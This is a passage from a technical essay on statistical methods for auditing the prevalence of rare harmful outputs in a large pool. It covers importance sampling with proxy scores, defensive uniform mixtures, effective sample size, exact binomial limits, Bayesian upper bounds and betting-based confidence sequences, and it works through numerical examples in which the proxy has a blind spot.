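*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a simple reason why the necessary sample size grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the sampling distribution. The weights on n draws can diverge from equal weights by at most log n, reached when one draw has all the weight. If the target diverges from the sampling distribution by more than log n, n draws can't represent it.

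For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis require the estimate to be accurate relative to the event's own probability, which is what an auditor needs. The relevant divergence is then from the sampling distribution to the harmful outputs alone. If all the outputs in a set have the same draw probability, its exponential is simply 1/Q, the number of draws at which the auditor expects to hit the set once. For the 500 harmful outputs in the unflagged group, this gives:

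- 2,000 draws for a uniform audit
- 8,300 under the square-root rule
- 2 million under proportional sampling

With only 5,000 proportional draws, the theorem implies that the chance of getting close to the right number for this set is at most 5%. The actual chance of drawing any output from the set is 0.25%.

The auditor has to apply this formula to each kind of harm separately. For all 1,500 harmful outputs together, it gives only 310 draws under proportional sampling, because the logarithm shrinks the very large weights of the missed third. The auditor can't rely on that figure, because the theorem is useful only when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. Here a third of the logarithms are far above the average, so the theorem allows an average error of more than 100%.

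The theorem isn't meant for choosing a sample size either. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a 95% guarantee would require a sample size of more than 6.55 × 10¹² times the exponential of the divergence. The lower limits on sample size are more useful, although some only show that small samples fail when estimating the worst possible quantity. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* (2024) derives limits for a given quantity instead.

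Researchers now use the criterion to design samplers. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study methods that aim the sampling at the single most likely way for a rare event to happen. As the event becomes rarer, the divergence and the relative standard error predict the same growth in the number of draws required, apart from constants. The guarantees assume that one way dominates, which is hard to verify when there are many random inputs. If none does, aiming at a single way can give a higher variance than plain sampling.

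### Why the sample does not reveal the problem

The auditor estimates the variance from the same draws as the total:

estimated variance = (1/n²) × Σ (y/q)² − T̂²/n, with the sum over the draws

A harmful output that the auditor did not draw adds nothing to this sum. In the blind-spot pool under proportional sampling, the true standard error is about 10,000, but 99.75% of audits produce an estimate of about 42. Like the estimated total, the estimated variance is almost exactly right on average, because it is enormous in the few audits that draw a harmful output that the proxy didn't flag.

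The labels don't reveal a problem either. About 10% of the flagged draws are harmful and the few unflagged draws are all harmless, as the proxy predicted. Finding no harm in the unflagged draws is 99.75% likely if the unflagged group has 500 harmful outputs and almost certain if it has only one, so it provides practically no evidence about which is true.

This difficulty doesn't arise when the outcome is common. Li and colleagues reused Zrnic and Candès's survey on Joe Biden's messaging, but with a predictor trained on very little data. Sampling by the predictor's uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling, but the intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. Many people approve and many don't, so even a badly skewed sample includes plenty of both, and the estimated variance reflects the bad weights. When harm is rare, a bad proxy can make the interval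 wrong as well as less precise, so the auditor needs intervals that remain valid even when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a small estimated variance does not reliably show that a sample is large enough. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance will be below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every problem of a standard scale, however badly the sampler covers the target. Since some problems need far more draws than others, a test that is likely to pass all of them at the same sample size can't be reliable. The theorem is a proof of principle, because its bound on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1.

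Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a more practical numerical example. The sampler flips 100 fair coins, and the weights adjust the results to represent coins that land heads 70% of the time. They estimate the average weight, which is known to be 1. In runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the actual error was not.

If the proxy misses a kind of harm, retraining it on the harms the audit finds can make it miss that kind permanently. Owen shows this with a method that moves the sampling distribution toward the failures found in each round. In one example, a failure occurs when either of two independent random numbers exceeds 6, so there are two equally likely kinds of failure. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the sampler had converged on one kind and underestimated the failure probability by about half. The method worked when a failure required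 both numbers to exceed 6, since there was only one region to find.

As an alternative to the variance, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight in a sample, averaged over repeated samples, against a threshold such as 1%. Proportional sampling in the blind-spot pool fails this check because the largest weight is typically about a quarter of the total. The square-root rule passes at 0.08%, but it misses all 500 outputs more than half the time.

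Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which their check fails. The sampler draws uniformly from a very long list, but half of the target's probability is on one item. Until the sampler draws that item, all the weights are equal and the check shows no problem. The blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance* tried the check on another problem and found that it could look fine just before the estimate went badly wrong.

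### Effective sample size

A common summary of a weighted sample is Kish's *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w², with both sums over the weights w of the drawn outputs

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. The idea is that n unequally weighted labels are worth about as much as n_eff equally weighted ones. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) estimates that thousands of publications use n_eff.

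The effective sample size does reveal some bad samplers. Owen estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length would take more than 70 days. Sampling with every task four times as long on average produced plenty of late projects, but the effective sample size was only 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single draw had 43% of the weight. In the blind-spot pool, proportional sampling has an effective sample size of about 5 out of 5,000, which should stop any auditor from trusting the estimate. But this warning doesn't always appear. In the 0.7% of audits that draw nothing from the unflagged group, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 5,000.

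The formula for effective sample size assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, which *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, calls "haphazard weights". A proxy-weighted audit violates this assumption because it deliberately gives low weights to the outputs that are most likely to be harmful. For the square-root rule in the blind-spot pool, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,216, which implies a variance 4.1 times that of a uniform audit. The actual variance is only 1.4 times that of a uniform audit.

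*An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* (Spencer, 2000) adjusts the formula to account for correlation between the outcome and the draw probabilities, but here the adjustment only lowers the figure from 4.1 to 3.8. It assumes that the leftover variation in the outcome is unrelated to the weights. That assumption fails here because labels vary far more in the flagged group, where the weights are smallest.

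The more serious defect is that the effective sample size does not depend on the labels. In the next table, the scores and the square-root sampling stay the same, and only the number of harmful outputs in the unflagged group changes.

| Harmful outputs in the unflagged group | Effective sample size | Labels a uniform audit would need for the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, as the proxy predicts | 1,216 | 307,000 |
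| 99 | 1,216 | 13,000 |
| 500 | 1,216 | 3,600 |

The audit's 5,000 labels are equivalent to anywhere from 3,600 to 307,000 uniformly sampled labels, so the audit can do worse than uniform sampling. Elvira and colleagues make the same point with a sampler that matches its target exactly. Its effective sample size is always the maximum, but its relative error grows without limit as the event being estimated becomes rarer.

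The effective sample size can also understate how precise an estimate is. When Owen lengthened only the four tasks that determined the project's finishing time, 200,000 draws had an effective sample size of about 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

A measure that ignores the outcome is still useful for estimating many properties of a pool from one sample. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review one bound that applies to every yes-or-no property, for estimates that divide by the sum of the weights. For the square-root rule in the blind-spot pool, it limits the typical error to about 6 percentage points. That would be acceptable for estimating the share of outputs written in English, but it is too loose for harm, which has a prevalence of only 0.15% in this pool.

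Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being estimated before applying the formula. In an audit, that means using only the weights of the harmful outputs found. If the audit finds one harmful output in the blind spot, the result drops to about 5, which is a clear warning. If it finds none there, all the harmful outputs found come from the flagged group and have equal weights, so the result is about 381, the highest value possible for that number of harmful outputs.

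## How much does it help to audit some outputs regardless of their score?

Choosing part of the audit sample uniformly at random prevents the worst failures of a bad proxy and loses little precision when the proxy is good. But it guarantees only the precision of a smaller uniform audit, so the auditor can still miss a few hundred harmful outputs that the proxy fails to flag.

### The defensive mixture

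Let α be the *uniform share*, the fraction of draws that ignore the score, and let s be an output's draw probability under the score-based rule. The overall draw probability is

q = α/N + (1 − α) × s

In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) proposed this for simulating rare events. Since q is at least α/N, no importance weight can exceed N/(nα). With 5,000 draws from a million outputs and a uniform share of 20%, the highest possible weight is 1,000. In the blind-spot pool, where the proxy misses 500 harmful outputs, proportional sampling alone gives each of them a weight of about 200,000.

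The auditor has to compute every weight from q, for both uniform and score-based draws. Weighting the score-based draws by s alone would also be unbiased, but it would bring back the weights of 200,000, and Owen notes that it always has a higher variance. Hesterberg also advises fixing the number of draws of each kind in advance, here 1,000 uniform and 4,000 score-based, instead of choosing the method at random for each draw.

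### What the mixture guarantees

Let M(q) be the sum of y²/q over the pool. This is the second moment of a single draw, and the variance of the estimated total is (M(q) − T²)/n. The mixture has two guarantees, each with a one-line proof:

Since q ≥ α/N, M(q) ≤ Σ y² × N/α = M(uniform)/α.

Since q ≥ (1 − α)s, M(q) ≤ Σ y²/((1 − α)s) = M(score-based)/(1 − α).

If 20% of the audited outputs are drawn uniformly at random and the rest by score, the second moment is at most 5 times that of a uniform audit and at most 1.25 times that of the score-based audit, whatever the proxy and labels.

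In a uniform audit of rare harm, T² is such a small part of the second moment M that M and the variance are almost equal. In a very good score-based audit, they differ substantially. Sampling with a perfect proxy would give zero variance, but mixing in uniform draws can make the variance positive, so no multiple of the proxy's variance can bound the mixture's. This is why Owen warns that a defensive mixture can have higher variance than an excellent sampler. The loss is small in an audit, since with a perfect proxy, 5,000 draws and a 20% uniform share, the standard error is at most 0.7% of the true total.

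*Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) removes even this loss. Over all possible samples, the ratios of s to q and of 1/N to q both average 1. If either average differs from 1 in the actual sample, the sample has too many of some outputs, and a regression can correct the estimate for that. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) proves that with the best regression coefficients, the variance is no higher than if the auditor had made only the αn uniform draws or only the (1 − α)n score-based ones, whichever has the lower variance. If there are only two groups, flagged and unflagged, the correction amounts to estimating each group's harm rate separately and multiplying it by the group's known size. Hesterberg found that a similar correction makes little difference when estimating small probabilities.

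If the proxy could be wrong in any way, only the first guarantee is useful. M(uniform) equals N × T, so the relative variance is at most 1/(αnp), which is almost exactly that of a uniform audit with αn labels. An auditor who spends 20% of 5,000 labels on uniform draws therefore gets at least the precision of a 1,000-label uniform audit. No other way of sampling can guarantee better precision than a uniform audit with all 5,000 labels, because draw probabilities sum to 1. Raising some above 1/N pushes others below it, and the harmful outputs could be among those.

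### The uniform share in the blind-spot pool

The table compares different uniform shares for 5,000 draws in the example pool, where the proxy is accurate, and in the blind-spot pool.

| Sampling | Standard error, example pool | Standard error, blind-spot pool | Chance of missing all 500 hidden harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 43% | 36% | 8% |
| Proportional | 43% | 667% | 99.75% |
| Proportional, 20% uniform | 25% | 47% | 61% |
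| Proportional, 50% uniform | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| Square-root rule | 17% | 43% | 55% |
| Square-root rule, 20% uniform | 17% | 34% | 37% |
| Square-root rule, 50% uniform | 18% | 27% | 21% |

Adding a 20% uniform share to proportional sampling lowers the standard error in the blind-spot pool from 667% to 47%. Each hidden harm found now adds only about 1,000 to the estimate. But the auditor draws only about 994 outputs from the unflagged group, 990 of them through the uniform share, and these include an average of 0.5 hidden harms. In about 61% of audits, the auditor still finds none and estimates the total at around 1,000 instead of the true 1,500. To find at least one with 95% probability, the auditor would need about 5,900 draws in that group, which exceeds the budget for the entire audit.

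An auditor who isn't sure about the proxy can benefit from combining the square-root rule with a large uniform share. Making half the draws uniform raises the standard error by only about one percentage point when the proxy is accurate, because the rule already sends most draws to unflagged outputs. When the proxy has the blind spot, the same change cuts the standard error from 43% to 27%.

Hesterberg generally used uniform shares between 10% and 50%, with larger ones for harder problems, and found that the exact value matters little unless it is close to zero. Zrnic and Candès tune the share on past data if they have any. When they collect labels one at a time and update the model as they go, they default to 50%.

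A mixture can also have more than two parts. Hesterberg's test case was an electric utility deciding how much oil to store for the winter, with a shortage probability of about 0.003. In each experiment, half of the 500 simulated winters were ordinary, and the other half were simulated so that a shortage was more likely. When that half all used the same change, the method was about 12 times as efficient as ordinary simulation at estimating the shortage probability. When it used seven different changes, one for each combination of the three winter months, the method was 55 times as efficient. An auditor with four proxies for different harms could give 20% of the draws to each and 20% to uniform sampling. By the same proof, the second moment would be at most five times that of the best of these five sampling schemes used alone. The proxies only target kinds of harm that someone has thought of,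 so the uniform draws still have to cover the rest.

### The same remedy in least squares

Sampling rows by leverage can also give some of them very large weights. In *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging*, Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013) derived the approximate variance of the fitted coefficients, assuming that the labels follow a linear formula plus random noise. Leverage sampling divides each row's contribution by its leverage score, and they warn that very small scores could make the variance arbitrarily large. Uniform sampling does not divide by these scores. They conclude that neither method always has the lower variance, even though leverage sampling has much better worst-case guarantees.

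The warning seems too strong for exact leverage scores. A row with a small leverage score has little influence on the fit, which offsets its large weight. The definition of leverage implies that sampling adds at most about dN/n times the variance of a fit to all the labels, compared with N/n for uniform sampling. An audit has no such offset, because a harmful output with a tiny score adds as much to the total as any other.

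Ma and colleagues addressed this by mixing leverage sampling with uniform sampling. In simulations with 1,000 rows and between 10 and 100 features, a 10% uniform share did slightly better than pure leverage sampling when the leverage scores were uneven. A 90% uniform share did notably worse. They recommend about 10%. Every row then keeps at least 90% of the probability it would have under pure leverage sampling, so the number of labels the worst-case theorem requires rises by at most about 11%. An auditor has reason to choose a larger uniform share because harm scores are less reliable than leverage scores.

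### Choosing the mixture from data

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (November 2025), Li and colleagues use data to decide how far to move from score-based to uniform sampling. They define a path from score-based sampling at ρ = 0 to uniform sampling at ρ = 1, with the same expected number of labels at every point.

On the linear path, ρ is the share of uniform sampling in a defensive mixture. On the geometric path, the method raises each score-based probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results to fit the budget. If the path starts from proportional sampling, ρ = 1/2 gives the square-root rule. Li and colleagues recommend the geometric path because it gave the most precise estimates of the three paths they compared on survey data.

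The geometric path sets no fixed minimum probability, which is a serious drawback for an audit. If the proxy scored unflagged outputs at one in ten billion, the midpoint would draw each of them only 0.3% as often as a uniform audit would. A defensive mixture with a 20% uniform share would draw them at least 20% as often, whatever their scores.

To choose ρ, the method needs an estimate of the average squared error of the prediction for each output, written ê². It then searches for the ρ that minimizes

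Σ ê²/q, summed over the pool, where q depends on ρ

This estimates the part of the variance that the sampling rule can change. The estimates ê² can come from past data or from a "burn-in" period at the start, in which the researchers collect every label. These labels count toward the budget.

If the score-based probabilities are already proportional to ê, they minimize the sum by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The method then always sets ρ = 0 and adds no uniform sampling, however bad the estimates are.

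The minimax version allows for errors in ê². For each ρ, it supposes that the true squared errors are ê² + ε, with the values of ε chosen to make the sum as large as possible. The only restriction is that the square root of the sum of ε² cannot exceed a limit c. The method then picks the ρ with the smallest worst-case sum. The worst ε is proportional to 1/q, so the worst case puts the most unexpected error on the outputs least likely to be drawn. It adds

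c × √(Σ 1/q²)

to the original sum. Uniform sampling has the smallest penalty, so a larger c moves the method closer to it. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, which means trying out values on labels held back for the purpose.

They tested the method on the Biden survey, on census data about age and income, and on three sets of texts. They used the texts to estimate the share of articles with right-leaning bias, the effect of hedging on politeness, and the share of headlines with misinformation. Each comparison used 500 trials and measured precision by the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same variance.

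On the survey, sampling by estimated error was much less precise than uniform sampling when the burn-in was short, but became better as the burn-in grew. The robust method was never worse than either at any burn-in length. It stayed near uniform sampling while the error estimates were poor and moved away from it as they improved. It also beat both on the census data. On the text tasks it was "essentially never worse" than either, and sometimes much better.

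In an artificial example with 7,000 items and a budget of 1,400 labels, the error estimates were about half the true errors in one region and 25% too high elsewhere.

| Method | Equivalent number of uniform labels |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | 1,400 |
| Sampling by estimated error | 1,213 |
| Robust method, one limit for all items | 1,491 |
| Robust method, allowing errors only in the underestimated region | 1,495 |

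In the last row, a classifier identified the underestimated region with over 99% accuracy, but knowing the region added almost nothing. The robust method turned a 13% loss into a gain of about 7%. A twofold error is mild compared with the error in the blind-spot pool, where the proxy underestimates the unflagged group's harm rate about 500-fold.

### Is it really never worse than uniform sampling?

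Li and colleagues write that their method ensures an estimate "never worse" than one from uniform sampling. The theorem behind this claim is asymptotic (it describes the limit as the amount of data grows) and assumes that the chosen ρ approaches the best one. They show that it does if the estimates ê² converge to the true squared errors, the best ρ is unique, and no sampling probability is too close to zero. Their evidence for smaller samples comes from experiments.

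An auditor of rare harm can't count on those conditions. Suppose the auditor of the blind-spot pool starts from proportional sampling, uses the proxy's scores as ê², and sets c to zero. On the linear path, the method gives a uniform share of about 24%. The resulting draws are almost the same as under the square-root rule, and the standard error is 43%, worse than the 36% of a uniform audit.

The minimax version could fix this, but only if the limit c were about 0.5, to allow for the hidden harm. With that value, the method would make about 88% of the draws uniformly, and the standard error would fall to 24%. To choose 0.5 by cross-validation, the auditor would need labels showing that the proxy is wrong about the unflagged group. A burn-in of 1,000 uniform draws finds no harm in that group 61% of the time, in which case the labels agree with the proxy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing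 the error limits poorly can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

### Reallocating after a pilot

Another option is to label a small pilot sample and use it to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. Hesterberg suggested choosing the uniform share this way, and Li, Tan and Chen (2013), in *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals*, studied the approach for mixtures with several parts. If the pilot has m draws with probabilities q, the auditor can estimate the second moment under any new probabilities q′ as

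(1/m) × Σ y²/(q × q′), summed over the pilot draws

He and Owen prove that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so a computer can easily find the shares that minimize this estimate.

But harmless outputs add nothing to the sum. If the pilot finds no harm, the estimate is zero for every possible q′ and can't help the auditor choose one. A pilot of 1,000 uniform draws finds no harm 33% of the time in the example pool and 22% in the blind-spot pool. Finding harm only in the flagged group may be more dangerous, because an auditor who follows the estimate would then move every remaining draw there. The auditor would stop sampling the unflagged group because the pilot found no harm in it, which is more likely than not even when that group contains 500 harmful outputs.

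To avoid this, He and Owen suggest giving each part of the mixture a minimum share. They prove that a small minimum raises the lowest achievable variance only slightly, by roughly 5% at most when each of two parts gets at least 5%. An auditor can also be more cautious in interpreting a pilot that finds no harm. If 990 pilot draws from the unflagged group are all harmless, the harm rate there could still be about 0.3% by the rule of three. If the auditor plans for that rate and a 10% harm rate in the flagged group, about 95% of the remaining draws go to unflagged outputs. This is close to a uniform audit, which is reasonable when the pilot has provided so little evidence about the largest group.

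Researchers who simulate rare events have a different remedy. In the cross-entropy method, which Owen used to show how sampling that follows past failures can miss a kind of failure, the update is 0/0 after a round with no failures. Researchers then temporarily lower the threshold for what counts as a failure and try again. An auditor whose labels record degrees of harm, rather than only 0 or 1, can do something similar by first looking for where milder problems occur. This works only if severe harms occur in similar outputs.

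Adaptive sampling gives an unbiased estimate in each round if every output keeps a positive probability of being drawn and these probabilities depend only on labels from earlier rounds. Some methods later use data from new draws to recompute the weights of old ones, and Owen notes that this makes unbiased estimates hard to get.

Combining the rounds can also introduce a bias. The standard advice is to weight each estimate by one over its variance, but the auditor can only estimate the variances, and rounds that happen to find less harm appear more precise. Suppose two uniform rounds, each of 2,500 draws, find one and five harmful outputs respectively, giving estimated totals of 400 and 2,000. Their plain average is 1,200. The estimated variance is nearly proportional to the number of finds, so weighting by its inverse gives 667. A round with no finds would have an estimated variance of zero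 and would take all the weight.

Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, avoid this by setting the weights before seeing any results, giving round k a weight proportional to √k. Later rounds count for more because adaptation should have improved them. If the variance of round k is proportional to k raised to a power between −1 and 0, the combined variance is at most 9/8 of the best possible. An auditor whose later rounds may be no better than the first could weight equal-sized rounds equally.

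## Which error bars hold when the audit finds few or no harms?

Exact binomial limits, calculated separately for each score group, and intervals built from a series of fair bets are valid however few harmful outputs an audit finds. Both are wide if the audit rarely drew from a large part of the pool. The two most common methods, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and the bootstrap, give much narrower intervals that are often wrong.

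This section uses the audit that samples the blind-spot pool in proportion to the scores, with a 20% uniform share. The pool has 1,500 harmful outputs, 500 of them unflagged. About 401 of the 4,006 draws from the flagged group are harmful. The 994 draws from the unflagged group are usually all harmless, in which case the estimated total is about 1,000 harmful outputs.

### Why the usual intervals fail

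The usual interval for this audit runs from about 906 to 1,094. Its width depends almost entirely on the 401 harmful outputs found in the flagged group, because harmless labels add nothing to the estimated variance.

A uniform audit has a milder version of the problem. In the original example pool, with 1,099 harmful outputs, the usual interval contains the true total about 91% of the time instead of 95%. The upper end is too low in 8.9% of audits, while the lower end is too high in only 0.4%, because audits that happen to find little harm also produce small standard errors.

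The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the labels already collected, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. After a thousand or so repetitions, the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. But if a uniform audit finds no harmful outputs, every resample also has none, and the interval is zero to zero. If the audit finds one harmful output in 5,000 labels, the resamples mostly contain between zero and three copies of it, so the interval runs from 0 to 600 in a pool of a million. The exact method described below gives an upper end of about 1,110.

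Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, met this problem when comparing updated language models with the original. If both models give the same response to a prompt, their scores are the same. If that happens on every draw, both the bootstrap and the usual interval shrink to zero. The researchers instead calculated how often the responses could differ without a difference having turned up. After 64 identical pairs, the responses could still differ up to 5.6% of the time. Since scores ran from 1 to 10, the average score difference could be as large as 0.5 points. Lowering that limit to 0.05 points would take 663 identical pairs.

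Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts with true success rates between 50% and 95%. Exact binomial intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in every case. The usual 95% interval often contained it less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less, when the success rate was high and the sample had fewer than 50 texts. Bootstrap intervals rarely reached 95% coverage when the true success rate was 95%. These results also apply to rare outcomes, because a 95% success rate is a 5% failure rate.

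Anglin also proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the sample before resampling. For the 994 harmless labels in the example audit, this gives an upper end of about 2,980 harmful outputs in the unflagged group. The figure is reasonable, but it comes entirely from the invented harmful label, and Anglin's simulations of single rates did not cover outcomes rarer than 5%.

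### Facebook's upper bounds

Torabi and colleagues replaced the bootstrap at Facebook with two Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the possible harm rates, and updates it with the labels. They wanted an upper bound that the true prevalence exceeds with a probability of 2.5%.

The company's experts thought they could pool labels over at most 30 days without hiding important changes in prevalence. At about a thousand labels a day, this gave about 30,000 labels per policy group.

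The simpler model, the bucketed beta-binomial, works in four steps.

1. Divide the range of classifier scores into K buckets of equal width, usually between 5 and 10.
2. Start each bucket with 1/K of an invented violating label and 1/K of an invented harmless one.
3. Add the real labels. If a bucket has v violating labels and h harmless ones, its violation rate has a beta distribution with parameters v + 1/K and h + 1/K.
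4. Weight each bucket by its share of all items, add up the means and variances, and calculate the upper bound from a normal distribution.

The calculation is simple enough to run as a database query. The second model, a bucketed Gaussian process, uses 100 narrower buckets and assumes that buckets with similar scores have similar violation rates. It can therefore use labels from neighboring buckets to estimate the rate in a bucket that has none.

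The researchers tested the models on simulated data, so that they knew the correct answer. They started with the real distribution of scores for two policies and a curve giving the violation rate at each score, which experts had fitted by hand to historical data. They drew samples using Facebook's weighted sampling method and generated each label at random, using the curve's violation rate for that score. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

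| | Prevalence 0.0003 | Prevalence 0.0026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap with 30,000 labels | Upper bound too low more than 2.5% of the time | Inaccurate |
| Bayesian models with 30,000 labels | Upper bound too low about 2.5% of the time | Inaccurate |
| Labels the Bayesian models need | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Labels the bootstrap needs | More than 20,000 | At least 100,000 |

At the lower prevalence, samples of fewer than 20,000 labels often contained no violations. The bootstrap's upper bound was then far too low. The Bayesian models tended to overestimate, which the researchers considered the safer error. The more common violation needed more labels because its rate varied much more with the score. For policies with high prevalence, all the methods gave the same results.

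When the audit finds no violations in a bucket, the estimate comes from the prior. If we apply the beta-binomial model to the example audit, with the flagged and unflagged groups as its two buckets, the unflagged group starts with half of a harmful pseudo-label. After 994 harmless labels, the model estimates about 500 harmful outputs in the group, which matches the true number only by coincidence. The upper bound is about 1,880, but it would be about 1,070 if we used the pseudo-labels for five buckets instead of two. Both bounds use a normal approximation, and the exact beta distribution gives a bound of 2,500 with two buckets.

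These bounds are not guaranteed for every pool. If the unflagged group had 2,000 harmful outputs, about 13% of audits with 994 draws would find none, and their bound of 1,880 would be too low.

In the simulations, the true violation rate was also a smooth function of the score, as the models assume. The beta-binomial model treats the labels within a bucket as a uniform sample, so it can be wrong if the sampling favors high scores and the violation rate varies within the bucket. The simulations included some such variation, but not a sudden cluster of violations at scores where experts had seen almost none. They show that the models work well when past experience is a good guide to how scores relate to harm.

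### Exact limits for each score group

An auditor can compute an exact upper limit on the harm rate without a prior. If the auditor draws n outputs uniformly from a group and finds k harmful ones, the limit u is the harm rate at which the probability of finding k or fewer is α, the error rate the auditor accepts. For k = 0, u = 1 − α^(1/n), which is the exact version of the rule of three when α is 0.05.

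Clopper and Pearson introduced the method in 1934. It requires uniform sampling within the group, but it makes no assumption about the proxy.

If 994 draws from the unflagged group include no harmful outputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2,990 harmful outputs in that group, and the exact formula gives 2,980. A better proxy for the flagged group would not change these limits.

Only more draws from the unflagged group can lower its limit. The table gives the exact 95% upper limit for that group under three audits of 5,000 draws.

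| Harmful outputs found in the unflagged group | Proportional, 20% uniform (994 draws) | Square-root rule, 50% uniform (3,070 draws) | Uniform (4,950 draws) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,980 | 970 | 600 |
| 1 | 4,720 | 1,530 | 950 |
| 2 | 6,260 | 2,030 | 1,260 |

The auditor adds the limits for the groups to get a limit for the whole pool. The chance that any limit is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the auditor divides the 5% error rate among the groups. In the example audit, allowing 2.5% for each group gives limits of about 1,100 for the flagged group and 3,670 for the unflagged one, or 4,770 in total.

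Dividing the error rate unequally works better here, because the flagged group's limit changes little with its error rate. Allowing 0.5% for the flagged group and 4.5% for the unflagged group lowers the total to about 4,200. A uniform audit of the same pool would typically find seven or eight harmful outputs and give an upper limit between 2,600 and 2,900, so sampling mostly by score has made the audit worse if the auditor's aim is an upper limit.

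Using many groups makes the limits much wider. Suppose the auditor splits the unflagged group into ten equal parts, each with about 99 draws and no finds, and allows each part an error rate of 0.5%. The ten limits add up to about 51,000, because the sum takes every part at its worst at the same time. Exact limits are therefore practical with two or three groups but not with Facebook's five to ten buckets, several of which might have no finds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reliability engineering and safety certification, where analysts monitor many possible failures, most of which never appear in the sample.

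### Confidence sequences from betting

Exact limits assume that the auditor fixed the number of draws in advance. An auditor who recalculates the limit after every label and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A *confidence sequence* avoids this by giving an interval after every label. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the auditor can stop at any time, for any reason.

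Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed confidence sequences that auditors checking a company's transactions can use to estimate the share of the total reported money that is misstated. If every transaction has the same reported value and is either entirely right or entirely wrong, this is the same problem as estimating the prevalence of harms in a pool of outputs.

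1. Choose a draw probability q for every output not yet audited. The choice can depend on all earlier labels.
2. Draw an output, label it and calculate Z = y/(Nq), a one-draw estimate of the harm remaining in the pool as a share of N.
3. For every possible prevalence m, keep an imaginary account that starts with 1 unit of money. Bet that the true prevalence is different from m by multiplying the account by 1 + λ(Z − m′), where m′ is m minus the harm already found, again as a share of N. The stake λ has to be set before the draw, and it must be small enough that the account can't go below zero.
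4. After each label, report every value of m whose account has never reached 20.

If m is the true prevalence, then Z equals m′ on average, so the bet is fair and the account averages 1 whatever stakes the auditor chooses. If the auditor stops betting once the account reaches 20, its average is still 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This result, *Ville's inequality*, is why the true prevalence stays in the reported set with at least 95% probability. For any wrong value of m, good stakes make the account grow, and the value eventually drops out of the set.

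For a uniformly sampled group, the auditor tests whether the harm rate could be 0.3% by betting that it is lower. Ignoring the small effect of sampling without replacement, each harmless label multiplies the account by 1/0.997 at the largest possible stake, so the account reaches 20 after 997 harmless labels. This matches the rule of three, but a single harmful label would empty the account permanently. At half that stake, the account needs about 1,990 harmless labels to reach 20, and each harmful label halves it, which takes about 460 more harmless labels to make up. Shekhar and colleagues set each stake from the results so far, aiming to make the account grow as fast as possible.

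In their simulations, the betting intervals were narrower than two older kinds of confidence sequence in every case. The transactions were a mix of large and small, and sampling in proportion to reported value took far fewer checks than uniform sampling to get an interval 5 percentage points wide. With uniform sampling, the researchers had to check every transaction unless they also used the fact that unchecked transactions could not be more than 100% wrong. This limit is useful when a few transactions hold most of the money, but in a pool of a million outputs, 5,000 labels would let this limit alone lower the upper bound only from 100% to 99.5%.

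### The largest importance weight

When an audit draws some outputs with higher probability than others, the stakes must allow for the largest value Z could take, which would occur if the output with the lowest draw probability were harmful. If that value is large, the stakes must be small, so each harmless label adds little to the account.

We can calculate the effect on the upper limit. Let W be the largest importance weight in the pool, 1/(nq) for the lowest q. With the largest possible stake, and if the audit finds no harmful outputs with that weight, the 95% upper limit on the total is approximately

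T̂ + 3W

where T̂ is the usual estimate. In the example audit, W is about 996, so the limit is 1,000 + 2,990, or about 3,990. Without the uniform share, W would be about 200,000 and the limit would be about 601,000. Half the stake would turn 3W into 6W and raise the example's limit to about 6,980, but it would also allow the account to survive a hidden find.

Large weights are a worse problem for simpler confidence sequences. Those based on Hoeffding's inequality use only the range of possible values, so their width grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that this can make adaptive sampling slower than ordinary sampling, and uses betting instead because it adapts to the variance in the data. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for rare harm even without large weights. The true prevalence is 0.15%, but the inequality gives a margin of 1.9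 percentage points for a fixed sample of 5,000 uniform draws, and 9.6 points with a 20% uniform share.

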